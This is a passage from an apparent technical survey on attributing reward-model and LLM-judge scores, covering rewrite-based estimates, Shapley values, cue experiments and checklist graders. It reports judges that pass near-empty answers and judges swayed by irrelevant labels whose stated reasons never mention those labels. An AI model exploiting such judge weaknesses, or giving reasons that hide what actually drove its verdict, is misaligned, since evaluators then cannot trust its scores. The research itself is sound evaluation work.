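Another test measured the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier. This effect should also be close to zero. The researchers built datasets of about 9,000 film reviews each. Across the datasets, the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to 0%. The naive estimate changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly moved.

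They also measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM, a public reward model, using about 5,150 responses from the HelpSteer dataset. The true effect was unknown, but it should not depend on how often helpful responses in the sample are also complex. The naive estimate rose as helpfulness and complexity became more correlated. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and those from double rewriting varied less.

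Checking that estimates stay stable across samples is a weaker test than comparing them with a known answer. Changing the sample does not change the estimate for any one response, so estimates that were all biased by the same amount would still look stable. The vowel and sentiment tests could expose such a bias, but only for rewrites that change a first letter or a review's length.

### Leading reward models

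Reber and colleagues then compared the naive and double-rewrite estimates for several of the best models on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that reward models' well-known preference for long responses may be mainly an artefact of the naive method.

The company NCSOFT built one of the models to correct several biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a bias towards length. By the double-rewrite estimate, the newer model improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

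The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers to general-knowledge questions, with ArmoRM's scores for each original and its two rewrites. The scores lie between about 0.08 and 0.17. Calculating the effect of length from them gives these averages:

| | Four short answers | Four long answers | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Double rewrite | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

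Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect, but they show how much the second rewrite can matter. It is unclear what that rewrite corrects, since rewriting short answers to long and back raised their scores by 0.025 on average, and rewriting long answers to short and back lowered theirs by 0.009.

Perhaps the short originals were more carelessly written. One begins in lower case and repeats a word, and GPT-4o tidied it up. GPT-4o may also fail to restore the details it cut from long answers, because it has to invent replacements or pad the text. If the lost details had raised ArmoRM's scores, the double comparison understates the effect of the original length. Comparing the facts and word counts of the originals with those of the second rewrites would help to decide between these explanations.

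### When two rewrites are not enough

The incidental changes cancel only if they are worth the same in both directions. Let $e_1$ be the average value of the incidental properties after a rewrite that adds the attribute, and $e_0$ their value after a rewrite that removes it. The double-rewrite estimate is then, on average,

$$\text{true effect}+e_1-e_0$$

Suppose GPT-4o adds a friendly opening whenever it makes a response positive, and the reward model adds 0.3 to the score for that opening. The estimate is then 0.3 too high for every response, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the error. The ATT and ATU are wrong by the same amount, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

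A different error arises if each rewrite makes the text more polished. When the original has the attribute, the version with the attribute is more polished, so the ATT comes out too high. When the original lacks it, the version without it is more polished, so the ATU comes out too low. The two errors cancel in the overall average if both groups are the same size, but a difference between the ATT and the ATU may still reflect the number of rewrites rather than the reward model's preferences.

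Additivity can fail too. In the film review example, the answer of 0.7 assumes that typing errors lower the score of any review by 0.5, so a negative review with the original errors would score 1.3. Suppose instead that the reward model penalizes errors less in negative reviews and would give that version 1.7. The effect of sentiment on the review as written is then 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3, but the double comparison still gives 0.7, which is the effect for clean text. The three measured scores are the same in both cases. Putting the original errors back into the negative rewrite and scoring it with the reward model could tell the cases apart.

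Sometimes the rewriter changes the attribute by changing the facts. One printed example listed what a degree in criminal justice enables graduates to do, and the negative version listed what it does not enable them to do. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. Comparing the negative version with either positive version gives a sentiment effect of about 0.07, but the score may have fallen because the negative version was false. Sentiment also hardly makes sense as an attribute of neutral questions. A question about folding clothes so that they are "always the same size" was rewritten as one about making them "annoyingly the same size".

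Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, object more generally that every edit combines the intended change with a particular wording. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the language model they tested changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens.

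Their example counts changes in either direction, so random sensitivity to wording always raises the count. RATE averages signed differences, so random increases and decreases tend to cancel. But when someone rewrites a single response and its score falls by 0.2, the comparison with paraphrases is essential, because a harmless rewording might have lowered the score just as much.

### Explaining one preference

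For the same reason, the 0.7 in the film review example would be a poor explanation of that review's grade. The two rewrites differ in wording by chance, and only averaging over many responses removes the effect of those differences. Rewriting one review many times would give a steadier figure, but only for one attribute, which the user must name in advance. Unlike Shapley values, the effects of different attributes also need not add up to the score.

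Reber and colleagues regard explanations of single comparisons as complementary to their method, and cite *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024). That paper alters responses along a set list of qualities and looks for changes that reverse the reward model's preference. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the set list with a language model trained to read two responses and describe specific behaviours that may have earned one of them the higher score. It checks each description by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score.

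In the best result on FsfairX, both predictions were correct for 48% of the behaviours, compared with 36% for descriptions by GPT-4o and 21% for the method of Jiang and colleagues. Even the best explainer therefore got at least one prediction wrong for about half of the behaviours.

These checks use single rewrites. If the rewriter also improves the text, adding a behaviour will seem to work too often and removing it too seldom. The results of He and colleagues fit this pattern, since adding succeeded more often than removing in 21 of their 24 combinations of explainer and reward model. Requiring both edits to succeed guards against behaviours that pass only because of the rewriter's polish, but it may also reject real ones because the polish hid the effect of removing them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) accepts imperfect single rewrites as training data for reward models.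 Its rewriter worsens one quality of an answer so that the reward model learns to score the result lower. If the rewriter also tidies the text each time, the reward model may learn to score tidy writing lower.

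## Language-model judges: noisy verdicts and emptied answers

A reward model gives the same response practically the same score every time, but a language-model judge writes its verdict as text, which can differ between runs. The judge's scale is often coarse, and its prompt also includes the question, the grading instructions and sometimes a reference answer. LIME and Shapley values don't account for this and treat any difference between two scores as an effect of the removed text.

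### Verdicts that change between runs

Language models usually choose each word at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 1.01 points at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0.

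Temperature 0 doesn't always remove the variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably come from how providers run the models, such as rounding differences between batches. The variation also depends on the type of task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), marks for structured questions hardly changed at temperature 0, but none of 60 essay scripts got the same total in all six runs. The totals, out of 100, had a standard deviation of about 3, and some scripts varied by up to 15 marks.

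Coarse scoring causes a different problem. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), judges scored 15 law-exam answers from 0 to 10 in half points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5. With such a judge, most deletions leave the score unchanged and a few change it by four points. Suppose an answer has three sentences whose content is worth 3, 2 and 2 points, and the judge gives 7.5 to any copy whose remaining sentences are worth at least 4 points in total and 3.5 to the rest. Any two sentences are enough for a 7.5 and no single one is, so all three get a Shapley value of 1.33, although one is worth more than the others.

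Some randomness can help, because averaging repeated verdicts can reveal differences that a single verdict at temperature 0 would miss. For example, if a judge gives a borderline copy 3.5 in 60% of runs and 7.5 in the other 40%, the average is 5.1.

### Which Shapley properties survive

Naudot and colleagues worked out which of Shapley's axioms still hold when the scores are random. They compared four methods but left out the additivity axiom because they never combine scores.

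| Method | Attributions add up | Interchangeable units get equal values | Units without effect get zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new score at every use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, stored scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

When we add up all the Shapley values, the score of every incomplete copy appears with both a plus sign and a minus sign, so it cancels. If the judge rescores a copy each time it is used, the scores may differ and leave a remainder. Storing the first score and reusing it restores the cancellation and saves money, since ten units then need 1,024 scores instead of 10,240.

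The other two properties are weaker than they appear in the table, because they apply only when the observed changes in score are exactly equal or exactly zero. A sentence that makes no difference on average will usually raise some noisy scores and lower others, so it will still get a small attribution.

The sliding window method computes Shapley values within a short run of neighbouring units while keeping the rest of the text in place, then averages each unit's values over all the windows that contain it. This loses two of the three properties, but the judge never has to score a nearly empty version of a long answer. With a window of three sentences, for example, no copy is missing more than three sentences.

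Naudot and colleagues illustrate their results with GPT-4.1-mini, which suggested diagnoses from lists of four to ten symptoms and did not grade anything. They warn that stored scores can make a model look less random than it is in use.

### How much noise reaches an attribution

Suppose each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, and the judge scores every copy once. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of these scores, so we can add up the squared weights to get the variance of its error:

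$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{k}}$$

The variance of each attribution is σ² with two units and 0.046σ² with ten, where the standard deviation is 0.22σ. If σ is 0.59, the figure above for temperature 0.5, each of the ten attributions has an error of about 0.13 points. If a ten-sentence answer scores 5 points more than a blank, the average attribution is 0.5 points per sentence, so the larger attributions are fairly reliable, but the order of the smaller ones is not.

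Most of this error comes from four scores: the blank, the unit alone, the answer without the unit, and the full answer. Each has a weight of 1/n, and for ten units they account for 86% of the variance, which makes them the scores to repeat first. Across all ten attributions, they involve only 22 different texts. Scoring each text ten times instead of once takes 198 extra calls, about a fifth more, and cuts the error from 0.22σ to 0.10σ.

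Attributions that add up are not necessarily more accurate. When each copy is scored once and the score is stored, the attributions add up to the observed difference between the full answer and the blank, but that difference has an error of 1.41σ. When a copy gets a new score at every use, the sum is off by only 0.68σ, because the method uses ten times as many calls. A better use of those 10,240 calls is to score each copy ten times and store the averages. The attributions then add up to the averaged difference, which has an error of 0.45σ.

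For long answers, users have to sample random orders of the sentences. With m orders and a new score for every copy, the judge's noise adds an error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$ to each attribution. For an answer of a hundred sentences, a hundred orders take about 10,000 calls to the judge. If σ is 0.59, the error is 0.08 points, which is larger than the average attribution of 0.05 in an answer that scores 5 points more than a blank. Grouping sentences into paragraphs would be a better use of the calls.

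Repetition removes only random error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found judges whose scores were precise but biased, each in its own direction, and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Repetition also doesn't remove a perturbation artefact that appears in every run.

### When the judge approves a blank answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges approve answers that contain almost nothing. If a pass/fail judge passes both the full answer and a blank version, the attributions have to add up to zero. Either every sentence appears worthless, or sentences that appear helpful are offset by others that appear harmful.

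An inflated score for the blank answer lowers all the attributions equally, as in the egg example, so their order stays the same. A mistaken pass for a copy that keeps only one sentence does change the order. In a ten-sentence answer, it raises that sentence's attribution by 0.11 relative to each of the others, on a scale where a pass counts as 1. Someone explaining a judge's verdict should therefore score the blank and the single-sentence copies several times and check the results before calculating attributions.

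### The rest of the prompt

The attribution of a sentence in the answer also depends on what else the judge is given. In the law-exam study, three judges received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer. The 15 candidates' answers came from a mock Thai bar examination, and law students had written most of them. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then repeated the scoring without the regulation, and again without the model answer.

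Agreement between the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer. GPT-5.4 Pro's average score rose by 0.87 points without the regulation, much more than noise would produce. The judge's repeated scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.39, which gives an error of about 0.14 for the difference between two averages over 15 answers. Without the model answer, one score moved by 3.5 points.

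It is simpler to keep the rest of the prompt fixed, including the model answer, and report what it contained than to treat the model answer as another unit with its own attribution. Without the model answer, the judge has a different task, because it has to work out the correct answer itself. The credit would also be hard to interpret. If a sentence earns two points only when the judge can match it to the model answer, the sentence and the model answer get one point each.

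Even then, low attributions may mean that the judge was relying on something outside the graded text. The judges in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) checked whether documents were up to date, but missed faults when a record supplied in the prompt had gaps. A warning that the record was incomplete, or wording that gave it less authority, restored most or all of the missed detections for Gemini and GPT-5.5, but also brought back false alarms. Since the documents stayed the same, one sentence about the record could completely change an explanation of either judge. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), prompt structure changed one judge's alignment score by more than 5 percentage points in one setting, whereas temperature changed another judge's score by at most 0.6.

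### Explaining verdicts with concepts

Some explanations divide the verdict among the checks in a rubric, as Asgari and colleagues do. Others name the ideas in the text that count for and against the verdict. Neither kind assigns numbers to pieces of the answer. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, take the second approach for judges that label texts as harmful or harmless. Their method CLoVE explains single verdicts, and GloVE combines those explanations into rules.

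One judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE goes through three steps for each possible verdict:

1. A separate language model argues for the verdict and condenses its argument into short concepts.
2. LIME finds the words that push the judge towards that verdict. Here they were "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
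3. A language model acting as verifier discards every concept that those words do not support.

In the resulting explanation, the question was harmful *because* of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context and the genuine inquiry. This contrast is useful to whoever writes the judge's instructions, since it suggests an exception for cooking.

GloVE collects the concepts from many such explanations and links those that appeared on opposite sides of the same verdict. It then repeatedly picks a group of similar concepts and has a language model propose common labels. A program called FactReasoner estimates which label follows from the most concepts in the group, and GloVE merges those concepts under it. Merging preserves the links, so the final rules have the form "harmful if X, despite Y". Such a rule applies only when X and at least one opposing concept are present,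 so a plainly harmful request with nothing in its favour may match no rule.

The verification in CLoVE is weaker than its name suggests. It only compares the concepts with LIME's words. It never adds or removes a concept and runs the judge again, so it does not confirm that the concepts are sufficient to flip the verdict, although Gajcin and colleagues write that it does. An artefact in LIME's ranking can therefore determine which concepts are kept. Readers no longer see the broken text, but the explanation still depends on it. A direct test of the culinary concept would be to rewrite the question so that it is about something other than cooking and have the judge label it again.

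Gajcin and colleagues measured how often the rules agreed with the judge. For Granite Guardian, agreement ranged from 71% to 98% over seven datasets, compared with 22% to 71% for GELPE, an earlier method that builds rules from words. For LlamaGuard, it ranged from 57% to 97%, and GELPE did better on five of the seven datasets. Some of the highest figures come from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which consist of harmful requests, so a rule that always gave "harmful" as its verdict would also do well there. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, agreement was 74% for Granite Guardian and 60% for LlamaGuard.

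In the user study, which also used XSTest, eighteen colleagues of the researchers saw rules from either GloVE or GELPE and predicted the judge's verdict on ten prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with GELPE, which is not a significant difference. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful (p = 0.04), but Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that people struggled to understand them. No group made predictions without seeing rules, so the study cannot show whether either kind helped.

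### Labels that should not matter

In cue experiments, researchers add a label that has nothing to do with quality and see whether the judge's verdict changes. This avoids broken text, since the prompt is complete and readable with or without the label. Because the researchers know what they changed, they can also check whether the judge's stated reason mentions the label.

In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between the responses in 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled the responses with sentences such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of the question pairs when it was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, but in only 42% when the dates were swapped. For Gemini the difference was 16 percentage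 points. Gemini's largest shift, 22 points, came from swapping the authorship labels "human" and "language model" on stories.

The stated reasons referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label. A later study, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found that how often a judge acknowledged a cue depended on the dataset. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* distinguishes noticing a cue from using it, so an acknowledgment would not settle whether the cue affected the verdict.

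The measured shifts are net figures, so opposite changes cancel, as in the classroom deletion tests. Small shifts may also be noise. If eight of 100 verdicts flipped at random, the net change would have a standard deviation of nearly three points. A shift of 30 points is too large to be explained by such noise, but the shifts of three to five points in some comparisons are weak evidence.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) added a placebo condition, using a badge that looks credible but carries no information. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries that the same language model had written to say the same thing. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. The table shows how often, in 1,000 comparisons, each judge preferred summary 1.

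| Judge | No labels | Labels | Labels swapped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the column for swapped labels is hard to interpret. If "summary 1" always means the same text, the judges kept preferring that text after the labels were swapped, so they were not responding to the label's content. If it means whichever text carried the language-model label, the judges preferred the text with that label each time. The paper's formulas fit the first reading, but some of its commentary fits the second.

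Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, a distance of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is implausibly low for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The reported figures may instead be something like the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

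Their remedy has the judge write notes with quotations, score from those notes alone, and then give a verdict. Without labels, the judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie, close to the 92% and 94% of two human annotators on a sample of 100. Adding labels hardly changed the judges' rates. The ordinary prompt also allowed ties, but the judges never chose one.

### Planting a cue to test an attribution method

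A label with a known effect could also test LIME or Shapley values. Suppose a judge scores one answer, and the prompt includes the sentence "This answer was written in 2025." The researcher measures how much the label matters by scoring many complete answers with and without it, several times each. The researcher then includes the label as one of the units, alongside the sentences of the answer. A faithful method should give it an attribution close to the measured effect. A second label with no measurable effect, such as a reference number, should get an attribution near zero.

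Removing the label, unlike deleting a sentence of the answer, leaves an ordinary prompt, so the correct value comes from texts that the judge would receive in normal use.

The test could expose an artefact that comes from emptied answers. With n units including the label, let $e_k$ be the average effect of adding the label to copies that keep k sentences of the answer. The label's Shapley value is

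$$\phi_{\text{label}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}e_k$$

Suppose the answer has three sentences and the label raises the score of the complete answer by 0.15. A judge with less to read may depend more on the label, so the label's effect could be 0.25 with two sentences left, 0.35 with one and 0.45 with none. The label's Shapley value is then 0.30, twice its effect on the complete answer. Listing the effects by the number of sentences kept would show where the excess came from. LIME gives nearly empty copies much less weight, so its estimate should be closer to 0.15.

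Several researchers besides Zhou and Shah have tested attribution methods on text classifiers with planted words. *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2021) proposes a protocol for such tests and gives an example in which one method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word in a review, while LIME ranked it last. SHAP did better in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), where it gave planted words larger values than other words, and those values shrank as the researchers weakened the link between word and label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) recommends running this kind of test before explaining a real model.

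There seems to be no published test of this kind on a prompted judge. The cue experiments compare the label's effect with the judge's stated reasons, not with LIME or Shapley values. They do make the test easier to set up, because they show that judges already respond to labels and don't need to be trained to. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) offers another suitable cue, since labels naming the author shifted the scores of identical research proposals, while the real author made no significant difference. However, a label is an easy target because it is a single sentence that can be removed cleanly. A method that finds it might still fail on a quality such as tone, which is spread over the whole answer.

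## Checklist graders: exact Shapley values over the checks

If a judge answers a list of yes/no questions about a response, Shapley values can be computed for the questions instead of the response's words or sentences. The altered inputs are then shorter checklists, and the response stays complete. Asgari and colleagues do this for graders that pass a response only if every answer is yes. They derive an exact formula that uses only the answers the judge has already given.

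They tested it mainly on security reports about 12 invented cloud systems. The judge receives a report, a checklist and an inventory of the system's true settings. The researchers planted the flaws themselves, so they know which reports should pass.

### Dividing one failure

In one of these systems, a storage account exposes payroll files to the public. One flawed report describes this correctly, then adds that the backup account also has a public container, which is false. The judge answers no to three of eight checks:

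- check 2, whether the report places public exposure only on the right account;
- check 4, whether it avoids claiming that the backup account is public;
- check 8, whether it is free of invented findings.

Let K be the full set of checks and F the set of checks with the answer no. A shorter checklist S fails the report if it contains at least one check from F:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S\cap F\neq\varnothing\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

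Here a value of 1 means a fail, so the attributions divide the failure among the checks. No output can fail an empty checklist, so v(∅) is 0 by definition and does not need to be measured.

To find the Shapley values, we add the checks one at a time in random order. A check with the answer yes never changes the verdict, so its value is 0. The verdict changes from pass to fail when the first member of F arrives. Each member is equally likely to be first, so each has a value of

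$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{|F|}$$

In the example, checks 2, 4 and 8 get 1/3 each and the other five get 0. Each of those three comes before the other two in 13,440 of the 40,320 possible orders. The general formula gives the same result but requires verdicts for all 256 subsets of the checklist.

Other ways of dividing the failure work less well here. Leave-one-out gives each of the three checks zero, because the other two still fail the report when one is removed. The Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, gives each check 1/4, so the values add up to only three quarters of the failure.

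### Credit, blame and unique catches

With a set of labelled outputs, we can add up each check's shares. Asgari and colleagues call the total over flawed outputs the check's catch credit, and the total over correct outputs its false-fail blame:

$$C_j=\sum_{\substack{i\ \text{flawed}\\ j\in F_i}}\frac{1}{|F_i|},\qquad B_j=\sum_{\substack{i\ \text{correct}\\ j\in F_i}}\frac{1}{|F_i|}$$

A check has a unique catch when it is the only one that fails a flawed output. The credits add up to the number of flawed outputs caught, and the blame adds up to the number of correct outputs failed.

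The table shows the judge's answers for all six flawed reports on the storage system. The three correct reports passed every check. A model had revised this checklist with access to labels for these same reports, so its perfect record is to be expected.

| Flaw in the report | Checks answered no | Share for each |
|---|---|---|
| Omits that logging is off | 5 | 1 |
| Invents a public container | 2, 4, 8 | 1/3 |
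| Puts the exposure on the wrong account | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1/4 |
| Invents an attack route | 7, 8 | 1/2 |
| Omits an additional weakness | 6 | 1 |
| Invents a container and omits the additional weakness | 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 1/5 |

Check 8 has the most credit, 1.28, but deleting it would not change any verdict. Deleting check 5, which has a credit of only 1, would let a flawed report pass. Credit therefore measures how much a check contributes to catching flaws, but unique catches are needed to tell whether the check can be safely deleted.

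These figures hold only for the present checklist. Any one of checks 2, 4 and 8 can be deleted safely, but deleting all three would let the report with the invented container pass. Check 3 has no credit because none of the six reports made the mistake it covers, but it could still be useful.

The shares also depend on how the checklist's author divided the requirements into checks. Checks 2, 4 and 8 all concern the same invented container. Merging checks 2 and 4 would give check 8 half of that failure instead of a third. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses a related problem in checklists used as rewards. It reduces the contribution of checks whose prerequisites are unmet.

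### When one failure is allowed

Some graders could pass a response that fails only one check. The value function is then 1 if S contains at least two members of F, and 0 otherwise. Suppose at least two checks fail, so the full checklist still fails the response. Swapping one failed check for another doesn't change the number of failures in S, so by symmetry all failed checks have equal values. Passed checks still have a value of zero, and the values must add up to 1, so each failed check again gets 1/|F|. The decisive check is now the second failed check added, rather than the first.

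If the grader allows one failed check, a response that fails only one check passes, so there is no failure to divide among the checks. Unique catches need a new definition, because deleting a failed check now reverses the verdict when exactly two checks fail, and the failing verdict then depends on both. The symmetry argument works for any number of allowed failures, but not for a pass mark based on checks with different point values.

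The rule for passing a report can matter more than the wording of the checks. With one model-written set of checklists, Asgari and colleagues found that allowing one "no" answer raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. When a model instead reworded the checks over three rounds, the share stayed at 5.6%. Allowing a "no" can also let more flawed reports pass.

### Strict checklists and strict judges

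A grader may seem too strict because of its checklist, though its users may blame the judge. Asgari and colleagues kept the reports the same and varied the checklist and the judge separately. With eight model-written checks per system, 2% of correct reports passed. When the judge gave a verdict without a checklist, 100% passed, but the main judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also passed every report that had missed a finding.

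Two checklists that both caught every flaw make a fairer comparison. The one with six hand-written checks passed 96% of correct reports, while the one with twelve model-written checks passed 4%. Most of the model's harmful checks required something outside the task. Replacing Sonnet with Claude Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5 changed these pass rates by only about four percentage points.

All three judges come from one developer, so judges from different developers might differ more. Even these three disagreed widely when the criteria were vague. On a general scale from 1 to 5, where only top marks counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

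A long checklist can be strict even if each check looks reasonable. If each of ten checks wrongly fails a different random 5% of correct outputs, only about 60% ($0.95^{10}$) of correct outputs will pass all ten. Accuracy can still be high if most outputs are flawed. One model-written set of checks passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones, which gives an accuracy of 89% if nine in ten reports are flawed.

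The effect also appeared with human labels. SummEdits contains summaries labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their source. RAGTruth contains answers and summaries labelled as faithful or as containing invented content. The table gives percentages for general checklists of increasing length.

| Checks | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught |
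|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 88.1 |
| 3 | 86.3 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 55.6 | 96.2 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 41.2 | 95.0 |

On RAGTruth, more than half of the faithful answers to questions failed a check against inferences beyond the source. Annotators had accepted light inference, which is often needed to combine several passages into an answer. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75% of the good responses passed. Much of the strictness therefore came from requiring a response to pass every check.

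### Using the values to control revisions

People often ask a model to review a checklist for gaps and ambiguity. In the security task, after Opus reviewed the hand-written checklists four times, the share of correct reports they passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. Opus also reviewed checklists that a model had revised using labelled reports. It deleted an open question asking about any other weaknesses from nearly all of them, once calling the question "vague". The share of unanticipated omissions these checklists caught then fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in the other.

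Over 12 such series of revisions, the reviewing models deleted 186 checks. Only two of these had any false-fail blame, but the starting checklists had little blame to remove. Of the 186, 78 had a unique catch, but this count overstates the damage because the researchers matched old and new checks by their wording. After two rounds on the storage system, for example, five of the six hand-written checks had no match, although the new checklist still covered the payroll exposure and the missing logs. When review started from the checklists revised with labels, the only catches lost were of unanticipated omissions.

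The evidence of harmful deletion is better for the checks that came from labels. The models deleted 71 of these checks, of which 56 (79%) had a unique catch. At the start, at most 13 of the 23 checks from labels (57%) had a unique catch.

Asgari and colleagues propose a Shapley gate that accepts or rejects each change to a checklist. It blocks deleting a check that has a unique catch, adding a check that has any blame, and rewriting a check so that it fails another correct output or loses a unique catch. A second gate, the freeze, protects checks that came from people or labels and blocks new checks that fail more than half of all outputs. For comparison, a regression test accepts or rejects the whole revision based on its results on a small labelled set.

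The next table shows the results after Opus reviewed checklists that had already been improved using labels. Each cell gives the percentage of good outputs passed, then the percentage of bad ones caught.

| Checklist | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 78.4 / 81.6 | 71.4 / 89.3 |
| After review, no gate | 58.8 / 85.7 | 48.2 / 94.6 |
| Regression test | 58.8 / 85.7 | 71.4 / 89.3 |
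| Freeze | 62.7 / 85.7 | 53.6 / 94.6 |
| Shapley gate | 64.7 / 85.7 | 58.9 / 83.9 |
| Shapley gate and freeze | 68.6 / 85.7 | 71.4 / 91.1 |

The combination did best on SummEdits, though it recovered only half of the lost passes. On RAGTruth it did about as well as the regression test, which needs no attributions. On the security reports, it kept nine of ten series within five points of their starting quality.

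The Shapley gate alone could not protect the open question about other weaknesses. Each system had only one report with an unanticipated omission, and the researchers withheld that report's label when they tested on it. The remaining labels showed no flaw that only this question caught, so the gate allowed the question to be deleted.

### Asking again with fewer checks

These calculations need no altered text because the verdict of any shorter checklist can be computed from the stored answers. They assume that the judge would answer each check the same way if the others were absent. Apart from noise, this is true by design when each check has its own call to the judge, as in the grader that *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) uses for medical conversations. But Asgari and colleagues put the whole checklist in one prompt, so they had to test the assumption.

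Between 2.1% and 3.5% of answers to the same check changed between shorter and longer checklists, compared with 0% to 3.2% when an identical prompt was repeated. This is reassuring, but even the shortest checklists had several checks, so no check on a list was compared with the same check alone.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) made that comparison with small open models. On yes/no medical criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same answer alone and in a list for 88.7% of criteria, but only 36% of responses had matching answers on every criterion. Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so noise cannot explain the difference. Agreement was 89.5% with two criteria in the list and 88.4% with eight, so most of the change came with the first additional criterion. A comparison of only longer lists would miss that change.

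Newer judges may have the same problem, but their answers are noisier. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two methods using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The methods disagreed on 12% to 24% of verdicts, while repeating the whole-list prompt changed 7% to 14%. Most of these criteria used graded scales. On the two sets with only yes/no criteria, the methods disagreed on 3% to 14% of verdicts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria also significantly affected graded scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

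Such dependence can make the 1/|F| rule wrong. Suppose the judge answers no to check 8 in the storage example only when check 4 is also on the list. Then every checklist on which the report fails contains check 2 or check 4, so check 8 never decides the verdict. The correct values are 1/2 each for checks 2 and 4 and zero for check 8, but the rule gives all three 1/3.

A direct test is to ask again with fewer checks. For this report, a researcher could:

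1. run the full checklist several times to measure the noise;
2. ask checks 2, 4 and 8 separately, which should each get a no;
3. ask the other five together, which should all get a yes.

With eight checks, the researcher could run all 255 non-empty checklists, calculate the Shapley values from the actual verdicts and compare them with 1/3. Each checklist should keep the checks in their original order so that reordering does not affect the result. A shorter checklist is still an ordinary prompt and the response stays complete, so any changed answers would come from dependence between checks or from noise, not from broken text.

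If the answers change, the user can switch to a separate call for each check. For Luna and Gemini, Rao and Callison-Burch found that this took about five times as many calls but cost only 1.8 times as much. The Shapley values would then explain the new grader's verdicts, which may differ from the old one's.

### The decisive check and the passage behind it

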